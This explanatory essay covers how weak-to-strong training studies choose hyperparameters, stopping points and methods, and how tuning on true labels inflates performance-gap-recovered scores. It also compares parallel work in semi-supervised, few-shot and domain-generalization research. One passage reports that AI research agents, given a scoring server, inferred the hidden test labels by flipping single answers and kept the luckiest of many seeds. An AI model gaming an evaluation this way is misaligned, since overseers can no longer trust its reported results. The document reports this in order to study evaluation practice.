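# Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points without ground-truth labels in weak-to-strong training

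## What does it mean to tune a student without true labels?

Weak-to-strong training means finetuning a capable AI model, the strong student, on labels produced by a less capable model, the weak supervisor. Some of these weak labels are wrong, but the student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and measured it on language tasks, chess puzzles and the scoring of chatbot answers.

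A researcher running a weak-to-strong experiment has to choose how fast the student learns, how heavily to weight each part of its training objective, and when to stop training. In most machine learning, people make these choices by trying several options and checking each against correct answers. Weak-to-strong experiments simulate a situation in which nobody has the correct answers, so tuning without true labels means making the same choices using whatever other information is available.

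Developers train assistants largely on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so they would be weak supervisors of a system that knows more than they do. The weak-to-strong experiment puts a small model in the person's place and a large model in the place of the superhuman system. Anthropic's researchers still use this substitution, as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains, and the underlying problem is still open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that current techniques for supervising hard-to-judge work may not scale beyond human level, and calls for ways to evaluate alignment methods on superhuman models.

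### The experiment, step by step

Burns and colleagues started with tasks whose answers they knew. They turned each of 22 public language datasets into yes-or-no questions, with the two answers about equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

1. They split the examples in half, keeping questions about the same passage in the same half, and finetuned a small pretrained model on the first half with true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
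2. They ran the supervisor on the second half and stored its predictions as weak labels. These were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", and not bare answers.
3. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. They finetuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

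Finally they scored all three models on fresh questions with true labels.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform its teacher because a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to indicate the task rather than teach it. But the student can also learn to imitate the supervisor, reproducing its errors along with its correct answers. Step 3 directly rewards this imitation. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would be a copy of the supervisor. The gain therefore depends on the student fitting the weak labels imperfectly, in a way that favours correct answers, which is why the settings matter so much here.

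Using small models in place of human supervisors may also make choosing settings look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues point out that their students never learned to predict what small models say during pretraining, whereas a future system trained on human text may predict human mistakes very well. That system would more easily learn to imitate its supervisors' mistakes, so a badly chosen setting could do more harm than it does in today's experiments.

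### What there is to choose

A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses and the training algorithm does not learn. Examples include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. In its replication with open models, the research group EleutherAI trained for three epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student. It also added a term to the training objective, with a weight of 0.5, that pushes the student towards confidence in its own answers. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the term in this setting, used a weight of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest, increasing the weight from zero to those values over the first fifth of training.

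Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive steps. Early stopping means keeping an earlier checkpoint because the later ones look worse. Two runs with identical hyperparameters can also produce different students if they use different random seeds, the numbers that fix the shuffling of the data and other chance elements. A candidate is the student produced by one combination of hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint. A selection rule is a procedure for picking one candidate, defined by the data it may use.

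To tune a model, people usually compare candidates on a validation set, which is a group of examples kept out of training. They then measure the final model on a test set, which is kept out of both training and comparison. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) states that this works in standard supervised learning because the training, validation and test sets all have the same kind of label for the same task. A candidate that does well on the validation set will therefore probably do well on the test set. This inference no longer holds in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the validation labels come from the supervisor and the test labels are true.

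EleutherAI lists the four splits that the experiment needs:

| Split | Labels | What it may be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training set | True | Training the weak supervisor |
| Student training set | Weak | Training the strong student |
| Validation set | Weak | Stopping the student's training and comparing candidates |
| Test set | True | Scoring the finished models |

The supervisor training set is easy to misuse because the researcher has its true labels and could check the student against them. Those labels stand for the education that gave the human supervisor her level of competence. A researcher who tunes the student on them implicitly assumes that verified answers exist for a task that people supposedly cannot judge.

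### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little about whether weak supervision worked, since 80% is impressive if the ceiling is 81% and poor if it is 99%. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. The formula also works with other measures. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one.

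Take an invented case. The supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, so the gap is 20 points. One training run yields a series of checkpoints, and three ways of picking among them give three different results:

| Choice (invented figures) | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 77% | 0.35 |
| Checkpoint that best predicts held-out weak labels | 78% | 0.40 |
| Checkpoint with the best score on true labels | 80% | 0.50 |

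Weak-label validation means choosing hyperparameters or a stopping point using held-out weak labels, while oracle selection uses true labels. The training was the same in all three rows, but a reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the method recovers half the gap.

Three points of accuracy became 0.15 of PGR because the formula divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. One accuracy point equals 0.05 of PGR when the gap is 20 points, and 0.20 when it is 5. Real gaps are often small. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one comparison has a supervisor at 83.80% and a ceiling at 93.40%, so a single point moves PGR by about 0.10. Uncertainty grows by the same factor. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a corresponding PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. PGR stops working when there is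 virtually no gap to recover. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets for this reason, because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999.

So the choice between checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy can determine whether a method appears to outperform other methods in PGR.

### Five levels of access

Selection rules differ mainly in what they have access to. From most to least, the levels are:

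- True test labels. The rule sees the answers on the same examples that later supply the reported score. Oracle selection belongs here, and so does a researcher who reruns an experiment with new settings until the test score looks good.
- A trusted set, meaning a small group of examples from the task itself whose labels somebody has verified. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a benchmark of training on labels from rules of thumb, assumes a set of this kind. It also trains a model on that set alone, as a check on whether the weak labels add anything.
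- True labels on other tasks. The rule gets no answers for the task at hand, but somebody has already found settings that worked where answers exist.
- Weak labels only. The rule can compare each candidate with the supervisor on held-out examples, as weak-label validation does.
- Unlabelled inputs only. The rule can run the candidates on new examples and examine their outputs, for instance how confident they are or how often they contradict one another.

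The two lowest levels are similar when the supervisor is a model, because anyone can run it on any unlabelled input and get a weak label with almost no effort. A rule that ignores those labels does so because its designer distrusts them. When the supervisor is a person, weak labels take time and money to collect, so the levels differ in how many weak labels are available.

Actual experiments mix these levels of access to true labels. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets, so the settings used on the remaining 14 relied on true labels from other tasks. They chose when to stop training on the language tasks by accuracy on held-out weak labels. They trained for five epochs on chess and one on the chatbot task, without early stopping.

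Training for a fixed number of epochs is still a selection rule, and its level of access to true labels depends on how the number was chosen. If someone chose five epochs after checking true accuracy on the same chess puzzles, the rule has used true labels, even though the final code never reads them. The same problem occurs in work on weakly labelled data. *SepLL* (2022) acknowledges that it used labelled validation examples to decide when to stop training, and that this would be impossible in a purely weakly supervised setting.

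### Scoring with true labels and choosing with them

Every experiment of this kind ends by using true labels, even though they are supposed to be off limits. Burns and colleagues address this in a footnote, saying that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, but that they allow themselves access to it for scientific and evaluation purposes. This distinction is sound, and a simple test is whether the experiment would have produced the same student if someone had deleted the true test labels before it began. If it would have, the labels only measured the student, and a person without them could have followed the same procedure and obtained an equally good model without knowing how good it was. Otherwise, the labels were part of the method, and the reported score is for a procedure that no one in the target situation could carry out.

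A student can be tuned without true labels even if the strong ceiling is trained on them, because the ceiling only sets the scale for performance gap recovered (PGR). Stopping the student at the step with the best true accuracy does use true labels for tuning. Burns and colleagues tried this, but called it cheating and not a valid method. On their language tasks, it raised PGR by about 10 percentage points compared with using weak labels to decide when to stop.

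Choosing on the test set also inflates the result because each measured accuracy is partly luck, and picking the highest tends to favour lucky candidates. In another invented example, 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 78%, and the test set holds 1,000 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average slightly above 80%. That would account for the whole apparent advantage of oracle selection in the earlier table, even though the candidates are equally good. The real inflation would be smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints answer the same questions in much the same way. Burns and colleagues note that their best test accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Selecting on one part of the truly labelled examples and scoring on another removes this inflation, but a real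 user still could not have selected that way.

When people look at scores repeatedly, scoring a method becomes hard to separate from choosing one. Burns and colleagues say that they evaluated against ground truth many times while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout. Wen, Qiu and colleagues met an extreme version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, when they had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The researchers removed every training and test label from the agents' workspace, but the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR in return.

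The agents could infer the labels from that single number. If an agent changes its answer to one test question and leaves the others alone, PGR goes up when the new answer is right and down when it is wrong. The agents did this for the questions they were least certain about. One also trained students with many random seeds, kept the student with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues conclude that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, and they recommend testing any method found this way on new datasets.

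### Selection regret

A rule that has to work without true labels will sometimes pick the wrong candidate, and selection regret says how much that costs:

selection regret = accuracy of the best candidate − accuracy of the candidate picked

In the invented example, the best checkpoint scores 80%. Weak-label validation picked one at 78%, a regret of 2 points, and keeping the last checkpoint has a regret of 3. Dividing by the 20-point gap converts these to 0.10 and 0.15 of PGR. Calculating regret requires true labels, so it is useful for studying selection rules in experiments, but a real user would lose the accuracy without being able to measure the loss. If the same test questions are used both to identify the best candidate and to score it, luck will make its accuracy look too high, and the regret of every other choice will look too high as well.

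Regret compares the chosen student only with the best candidate in the pool. If every student in the pool copies the supervisor's errors, even a random choice has almost no regret, although PGR stays near zero. Widening the pool can raise both the chosen student's accuracy and its regret, because the selection rule may find a better student than before but miss the new best one. Regret therefore needs to be reported with the chosen student's accuracy.

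In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) use the same term, regret, for the related decision of how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, and they measure it in squared error. They construct two possible worlds that look identical without true labels, so no procedure can keep its expected regret low in both, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

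## How much of the reported gain depends on tuning with true labels?

The clearest measurements come from Burns and colleagues, who compared the same training runs under different stopping rules. On their language tasks, keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, and about 10 points higher than stopping with weak labels. Weak-label stopping therefore captured roughly a third of the benefit of stopping with true labels. This fraction is approximate because the figures are medians over many supervisor-student pairs and datasets, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

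On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, stopping by true labels typically gained about 5 points over the last checkpoint. This is a large relative improvement, since plain training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues give no figure for stopping by weak labels on this task.

The benefit depends on the size gap between the two models. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy usually rose until the end of training, so training to the end lost nothing. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives a theoretical counterpart, in which a network stopped early has fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones. On language tasks with these large gaps, true-label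 stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 points. Weak-label stopping therefore lost more in the pairs that most resemble a person supervising a far more capable system.

These differences are selection regret converted to PGR, and they cover only the choice among checkpoints of one run. Also using true labels to pick the learning rate, loss weights and random seed could produce a larger gain.

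### The confidence loss

The confidence term in the training objective made the stopping point matter less. In plain training, the student's loss on an example is the cross-entropy between its own probability and the weak label, a penalty that is smallest when the two match. The confidence loss adds a second target, which is the student's own current answer:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

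Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes", f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The student's probability is converted to a yes-or-no answer, f̂_t(x), which is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Together, the two parts are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the blended target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

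Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3, and so towards answering "no". With α at 0.5 the target becomes 0.65, and with α at 0.75 it becomes about 0.83. Once α reaches 0.5, the target can't fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's yes-or-no answer, however sure the supervisor is. Since α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, the weak labels have most of their influence early, and afterwards the loss preserves the student's existing answers.

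This probably explains why the confidence loss made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping with true labels instead of weak labels added about 15 PGR points under plain training and about 5 with the confidence loss.

The stopping rule therefore affects comparisons between methods as well as each method's score. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, an advantage of about 55 points. If both methods had stopped on true labels, plain training would have gained about 10 points more than training with the confidence loss, reducing the advantage to about 45. This is a rough estimate, since the figures come from different groups of model pairs. Still, part of the confidence loss's benefit is protection against a bad stopping point,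 which someone with true labels would not need.

Whether to use the loss at all is also a choice. Burns and colleagues found it slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. With an 8-billion-parameter student, EleutherAI found it better on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither of its two significance tests reached the usual 5% level (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). A user without true labels would have to guess whether their two models are far enough apart for the loss to help.

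### Which headline results were exposed

None of the main scores in the original experiments used true-label stopping. For the language results, including the rise to nearly 80%, Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training the students. On chess and reward modelling, they kept the final student after a fixed number of epochs, and they do not explain how they chose that number. The main reward-modelling result of about 10% therefore excludes the 5 points that true-label stopping would have added.

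In one exception, reported in an appendix, the researchers combined true-label stopping with generative finetuning for reward modelling. Generative finetuning means training the model further on the text of the task without using the preference labels. The two improvements added up, and the results became competitive with those on language and chess. That comparison depends partly on true-label stopping, which real users couldn't apply because they wouldn't have the true labels.

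On chess, some students trained for a fixed number of epochs on labels from much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without finetuning. True labels would have revealed this, and a selection rule that used them would have kept the original model if that were an option.

True labels also guided the choice of method. The paper's opening chart shows the best method in each setting: the confidence loss for language, bootstrapping for chess and generative finetuning for reward modelling. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then trains a larger one, and so on up to the final student. In preliminary tests, it brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found out which method worked best in each setting by scoring them against true labels. Without such labels, a user facing a new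 task would not know which of the three to pick.

Holding back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets during development protects the language results fairly well, because a method that suited only the development datasets should have done worse on the others. Chess and reward modelling each had one dataset, so the unseen larger model is the only check. In those two settings, the choice of method may matter more than the choice of checkpoint, but the paper does not measure the effect of method choice.

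### Balanced classes

Burns and colleagues also used true labels in a less visible way, to balance the data before training. If one answer made up more than 55% of a language dataset, they randomly dropped examples with that answer until the two classes were equal. For multiple-choice questions, they kept as many wrong options as right ones. Both steps require knowing the correct answers to the questions the student will train on.

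The confidence loss uses this balance by adjusting its threshold t so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. This gives the student a correct fact about the task, that half of the answers are positive, which nobody would know if the questions were unlabelled. EleutherAI did much the same by setting the threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

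Burns and colleagues note that in an unbalanced dataset the proportion should come from the supervisor's predictions. This requires no true labels, but the estimate can be wrong. If 30% of the true answers are "yes" and the supervisor gets 20% of the questions in each class wrong, it will answer "yes" 38% of the time. Forcing that proportion on the student would turn some correct answers into errors.

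The balancing mechanism had little or no effect for most model pairs and datasets, though it helped significantly in a few settings. Related losses that reward confidence performed poorly when the training data were highly unbalanced or when the researchers left the mechanism out. The mechanism probably contributed little to the reported language gains on average, but those gains come from datasets built in a way that made its assumption true.

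### The best of twenty equal candidates

Picking the highest of many test scores also raises the reported result by luck, and a short calculation gives the cost in PGR.

Take 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and score each on 1,000 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or 1.37 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.6 points, above the true value. With a gap of 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, reporting that score would inflate PGR by about 0.26 through chance alone.

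The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 3.4 points with 100. A larger test set reduces it more effectively. With 5,000 questions, the number of puzzles in the chess test of Burns and colleagues, 20 candidates would inflate the result by about 1.1 points.

How far similar candidates reduce this inflation depends on how often their answers differ. They usually face the same test questions, and an easy set raises every score without giving any candidate an advantage. Two candidates can differ only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For two independent candidates at 75%, that happens on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the questions. For neighbouring checkpoints of one run the share is much lower. If it is the same for every pair of candidates, the inflation shrinks with its square root:

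| Questions that exactly one of two candidates gets right | Inflation from picking the best of 20 | In PGR, with a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (independent) | 2.6 points | 0.26 |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1.3 points | 0.13 |
| 4% | 0.8 points | 0.08 |

The inflation is also smaller when the candidates differ in true quality, because the highest-scoring candidate is then more likely to be the best one. So 2.6 points is a worst case for 20 candidates on a test of this size. But even the inflation in the last row of the table is large compared with many claimed improvements, and a search over different seeds or loss functions would produce less similar candidates than the checkpoints of one run.

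### What later work chose by

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, show how much can depend on one setting, the threshold for filtering questions. Their supervisor answers each mathematics question ten times, and they keep the question only if the most common answer's share of the ten reaches the threshold. They train the student on the remaining questions, have it answer the discarded ones, filter those answers in the same way, and then train the original model again on both sets.

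They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The PGRs they highlight range from 90% to 127%, and each belongs to the combination of thresholds with the best test accuracy. They describe no validation set. But they also publish the result for every threshold they tried, which makes it possible to estimate what a user without true labels could have expected. For the first stage of the method, the results are:

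| Student and benchmark | PGR without filtering | Worst threshold | Average over thresholds | Best threshold, as highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 7% | 60% | 86% | 99% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51% | 70% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36% | −13% | 68% | 113% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 66% | 7% | 66% | 120% |

On GSM8K, every threshold beat training without a filter, and choosing the threshold with true labels added 13 points for Llama 3 and 6 for DeepSeek. On MATH, the DeepSeek students were on average exactly as accurate as the one trained without a filter, so picking a threshold at random would have given no expected gain.

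Copying the best threshold from the other model would not have helped either. Llama 3's best threshold on MATH, 70%, gave DeepSeek a PGR of 61%, which was lower than with plain training. DeepSeek's best threshold, 30%, gave Llama 3 the same PGR as training without the filter. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best thresholds vary significantly between tasks and datasets, and leave automatic selection to future research.

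Luck probably also contributed to the highest score. Shi and colleagues used a MATH test set of 500 questions and later repeated the DeepSeek evaluation on about 5,000. The top student's PGR fell from 127% on the small set to 107% on the large one. They attribute the lower values to the supervisor's weaker score on the larger set, but that alone would have lowered the PGR only to about 121%. The ceiling was also higher, and the student's accuracy fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. Nine other students from the second stage lost an average of 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the top student. We would expect a difference of about half a point if the top student had been a little lucky, but ten students are too few to be sure.

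*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoided the problem by fixing its settings. It took the default hyperparameters from OpenAI's published code and used the same values for its own method's four additional settings in all experiments. The method still used true labels from another task to train a classifier that predicts whether the student knows an answer. Accuracy on SciQ's science questions ranged from 89.8% to 90.7% depending on which of three labelled datasets trained the classifier, a difference of about 0.09 in PGR. The main result uses the dataset that gave 90.6%, so the paper did not simply report the best of the three.

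Default settings can also depend on true labels. If OpenAI's defaults reflect the tuning for the original paper, somebody chose them by looking at true accuracy on some of the 22 language datasets. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with random numbers in their charts, so a later researcher who tests on SciQ cannot tell from those charts whether SciQ was used for tuning.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also held the training recipe fixed. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether a weak label is correct, and kept the labels it scored highest. Every selection method they compared kept the same number of examples, so none could gain from a better choice of quantity. For general knowledge and mathematics, they trained the network on true labels from a different benchmark, but for chess they used other puzzles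 from the same collection, which amounts to having a trusted set for the task. For users who may not know how many weak labels to keep, they propose choosing the cut-off with a small labelled sample from the target task.

True-label tuning can also affect research on label-free prediction. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests whether a quantity computed from the models' internal representations predicts how well weak-to-strong training will work. In one experiment, the researchers tuned the predictor's settings for each dataset over a grid of 98 combinations and reported the best result. In a different experiment, they varied the settings and found a positive correlation under most of them, so the relationship does not seem to be an artefact of the search. But the strength reported in the tuned experiment is a best case, because a user without true labels could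 not know which combination predicts best.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, describe no validation set in their main text. Unlike many experiments, theirs also compare the student with the strong model before any weak-label training. On mathematics, finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak labels often made it substantially worse. They argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the strong model it started from. By that standard, one must also decide whether to train at all, and PGR cannot settle this because it compares the student with its supervisor.

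EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, but used true labels more freely to explore probes, simple classifiers fitted to the student's internal activations. The team varied the probes' settings, compared the scores with those of the weak labels, and found nothing clearly better than its original choice. Tuning on true labels inflates scores, yet the probes still did worse overall than ordinary finetuning. They would be unlikely to do better without that advantage, so this use of true labels does not weaken the conclusion.

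The table sorts these works by the data that decided the reported setting:

| Work | Basis of choice | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language | Weak labels | Stopped on held-out weak labels; tuned other settings with true labels on some datasets |
| Burns and colleagues, chess and reward modelling | Fixed settings | Kept the last checkpoint |
| EleutherAI | Weak labels | Stopped on held-out weak labels |
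| Shi and colleagues | True labels | Highlighted the thresholds with the best test accuracy; published all of them |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Fixed settings | OpenAI's defaults; true labels from other tasks for a classifier |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Fixed settings | Same recipe and number of examples for every method; true labels for the filter |
| *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | True labels in one experiment | Best of a grid of predictor settings for each dataset |
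| Somerstep and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | No validation set described |

Six later works are too few to show how common each practice is. Among the works in the table, only Burns and colleagues directly compare a score from a rule a real user could follow with one from true-label selection. Readers can reconstruct such a comparison from the full results of Shi and colleagues. For the rest, readers cannot tell from the reported scores how much better the same method would have looked with true-label tuning, or how much worse without whatever true labels were used.

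## What did research on learning from few labels find about hidden validation sets?

Researchers in older fields have also tuned methods with labels that a real user would lack. Semi-supervised learning, few-shot learning and training under distribution shift are all meant to work with few or no correct labels for the task. In each field, someone eventually examined how researchers chose their settings and found that they either relied heavily on extra labels or didn't explain their choices. They then measured how well the methods performed when the settings were chosen by rules a real user could follow.

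### Semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate this by discarding most of the training labels from a fully labelled dataset. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that these researchers kept the validation labels. In many papers using SVHN, a collection of digit images, researchers trained models on 1,000 labels and tuned hyperparameters on about 7,000 more. In practice, anyone with 8,000 labels would have trained on most of them.

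Oliver and colleagues rebuilt five methods on the same network and gave each one 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search. When they gave the same budget to a baseline trained only on the labelled images, the methods' advantage shrank. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an earlier paper had reported that the Π-model cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. In the rebuilt version, the error fell from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 22.5. The gain shrank mostly because the baseline was better, but the networks also differed, so tuning alone can't explain the change.

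They then asked how many validation labels it takes to tell two methods apart. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an error rate measured on n examples, V, strays from its true value, E[V], by p or more:

P(|V − E[V]| < p) > 1 − 2·exp(−2np²)

Setting p to 0.01 and solving for n shows that about 18,400 examples are enough to be 95% sure of being within one percentage point. The bound is conservative because it holds for any error rate. At an error rate of 16%, the usual normal approximation gives about 5,200, which is still more than the 4,000 labels available for training.

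Oliver and colleagues also tested whether validation sets could distinguish the methods, by scoring trained models on ten separate validation sets drawn from SVHN. They could distinguish some of the methods with 1,000 validation images, as many as in the training set, but not with 100, which they considered a realistic number. Scores from 100 images were too noisy. By a rough calculation, such a score has a standard error of 2.3 points at an error rate of 5.6%, which equals the gap between the best and worst of the five methods. Because methods scored on the same images share some sampling error, Oliver and colleagues also measured the differences between methods directly, but at realistic sizes the uncertainty was still larger than the differences.

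Their own main results used the standard large validation sets, so even the reduced gains assume labels that a user wouldn't have.

Some later researchers changed their practice. *DMT* (2020) used 200 validation images on CIFAR-10, where most earlier work had used 5,000. With only 200 images, each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point, so *DMT* scored each correct answer by the probability the model gave it, which separates similar settings more finely. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) repeated the advice about small validation sets as general guidance.

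Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, went further and tuned without any validation labels. They computed seven statistics from each candidate model's features and outputs on unlabelled images, ranked the candidates by each statistic, and picked the one with the best average rank. They used seven because earlier work had found no single statistic reliable. On two pretrained vision models, finetuning on only a few labelled images per class often matched or beat four semi-supervised methods that also used the unlabelled images. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one, but it tests each method together with the seven-statistic rule, so a method could do poorly because the rule failed to find its good settings.

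### Few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a language model learns a task from a handful of labelled examples, often placed in its prompt. Its performance depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and, if the model is finetuned, on the training settings. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) observed that researchers were choosing both with large labelled sets. They called this "tuned few-shot learning" and reserved "true few-shot learning" for cases where only the handful of labelled examples is available. They found the same practice in work that claimed to need no examples. The published code for CLIP, OpenAI's image classifier, showed that its developers had tuned prompts and class names on the 1.28 million labelled training images of ImageNet, the benchmark on which they reported its accuracy.

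Perez and colleagues tested two rules that use only the few labels. Both divide the labelled examples into K groups, called folds, and measure the loss L on examples that the model has not yet seen.

Cross-validation holds out each fold in turn and trains on all the others:

CV = average over k of L(train on every fold except k, test on fold k)

Minimum description length takes the folds in order and trains only on the earlier ones:

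MDL = average over k of L(train on folds 1 to k − 1, test on fold k)

The second name comes from data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the questions and the same model, and the sender must send the answers. If the model gives an answer probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits. If both sides update the model after every answer, the total number of bits measures how quickly the model learned the task, and a good prompt makes the message short.

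With five examples and one per fold, cross-validation averages the scores of five predictions, each made after seeing the other four examples. Description length averages the scores of predictions made after zero, one, two, three and four examples, so it also favors prompts that work well with fewer examples. Perez and colleagues scored predictions by their log-probability because accuracy on five examples can take only six values and would leave many prompts tied.

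They tried both rules on LAMA, a benchmark with 41 types of fact, such as people's birthplaces, using about 12 prompts for each type and nine language models. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. The rules achieved only 20–40% of the improvement that the best prompt would have given over a random one. This is close to the result from Burns and colleagues, where stopping based on weak labels captured a third of the possible improvement, although they measured improvement from the last checkpoint rather than from a random choice.

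Cross-validation was also riskier than its average result suggests. For most model sizes, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance that it lowered accuracy by around 13%. For the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. Neither more computation nor more examples, up to 40, reliably helped.

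Perez and colleagues then turned to ADAPET, a finetuning method that led the few-shot results on the SuperGLUE language benchmark. They used 32 labelled examples per task to choose among 16 combinations of stopping point and one other setting, the share of words hidden during training:

| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the large labelled set | 77.2 | 0 |
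| At random (average of all 16) | 73.9 | 3.3 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 | 3.8 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 4.2 |
| Worst on the large labelled set | 69.4 | 7.8 |

Both rules did slightly worse than chance. Picking and scoring the best settings on the same questions probably inflates the regrets a little, but this doesn't affect the comparison with random choice. ADAPET's published score was 77.3, ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1. With settings chosen from 32 labels, it fell behind both. Perez and colleagues did not retune the earlier methods, whose published scores may also have benefited from hidden labels. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings for ADAPET would take several thousand examples.

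Perez and colleagues recommend counting every validation example among the examples a method uses, and listing every prompt and setting considered. They also warn against borrowing settings that others tuned on the same benchmark, a risk when using OpenAI's defaults in weak-to-strong work.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares rules for choosing a checkpoint across validation sets of 32 to 1,024 questions. It reports separately whether a rule beats picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and whether it beats keeping the last checkpoint, since a rule can do the first without the second.

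### Training under distribution shift

In domain generalization, researchers have plenty of correct labels, but they come from different kinds of data than the model must work on. The model trains on several kinds, called domains, such as photographs and paintings, and is then tested on one it has never seen, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some researchers chose hyperparameters by little-studied heuristics, while others didn't explain how they chose them and so may have used the test data.

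One study compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under three selection rules. The first rule picks the candidate that does best on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on average on the left-out domains. The third, oracle selection, picks the candidate that does best on the test domain, but it allows only 20 settings per method and no early stopping. The study repeated the whole comparison three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

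Plain training, which minimises the error on all the domains pooled together, did about as well as anything designed for the problem. No method beat its average by more than one point under any rule. The order of the methods did change, as four of the nine show:

| Method | Held-out images from training domains | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
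| IRM | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |
| MMD | 66.8% (joint 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |
| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (joint 3rd) |

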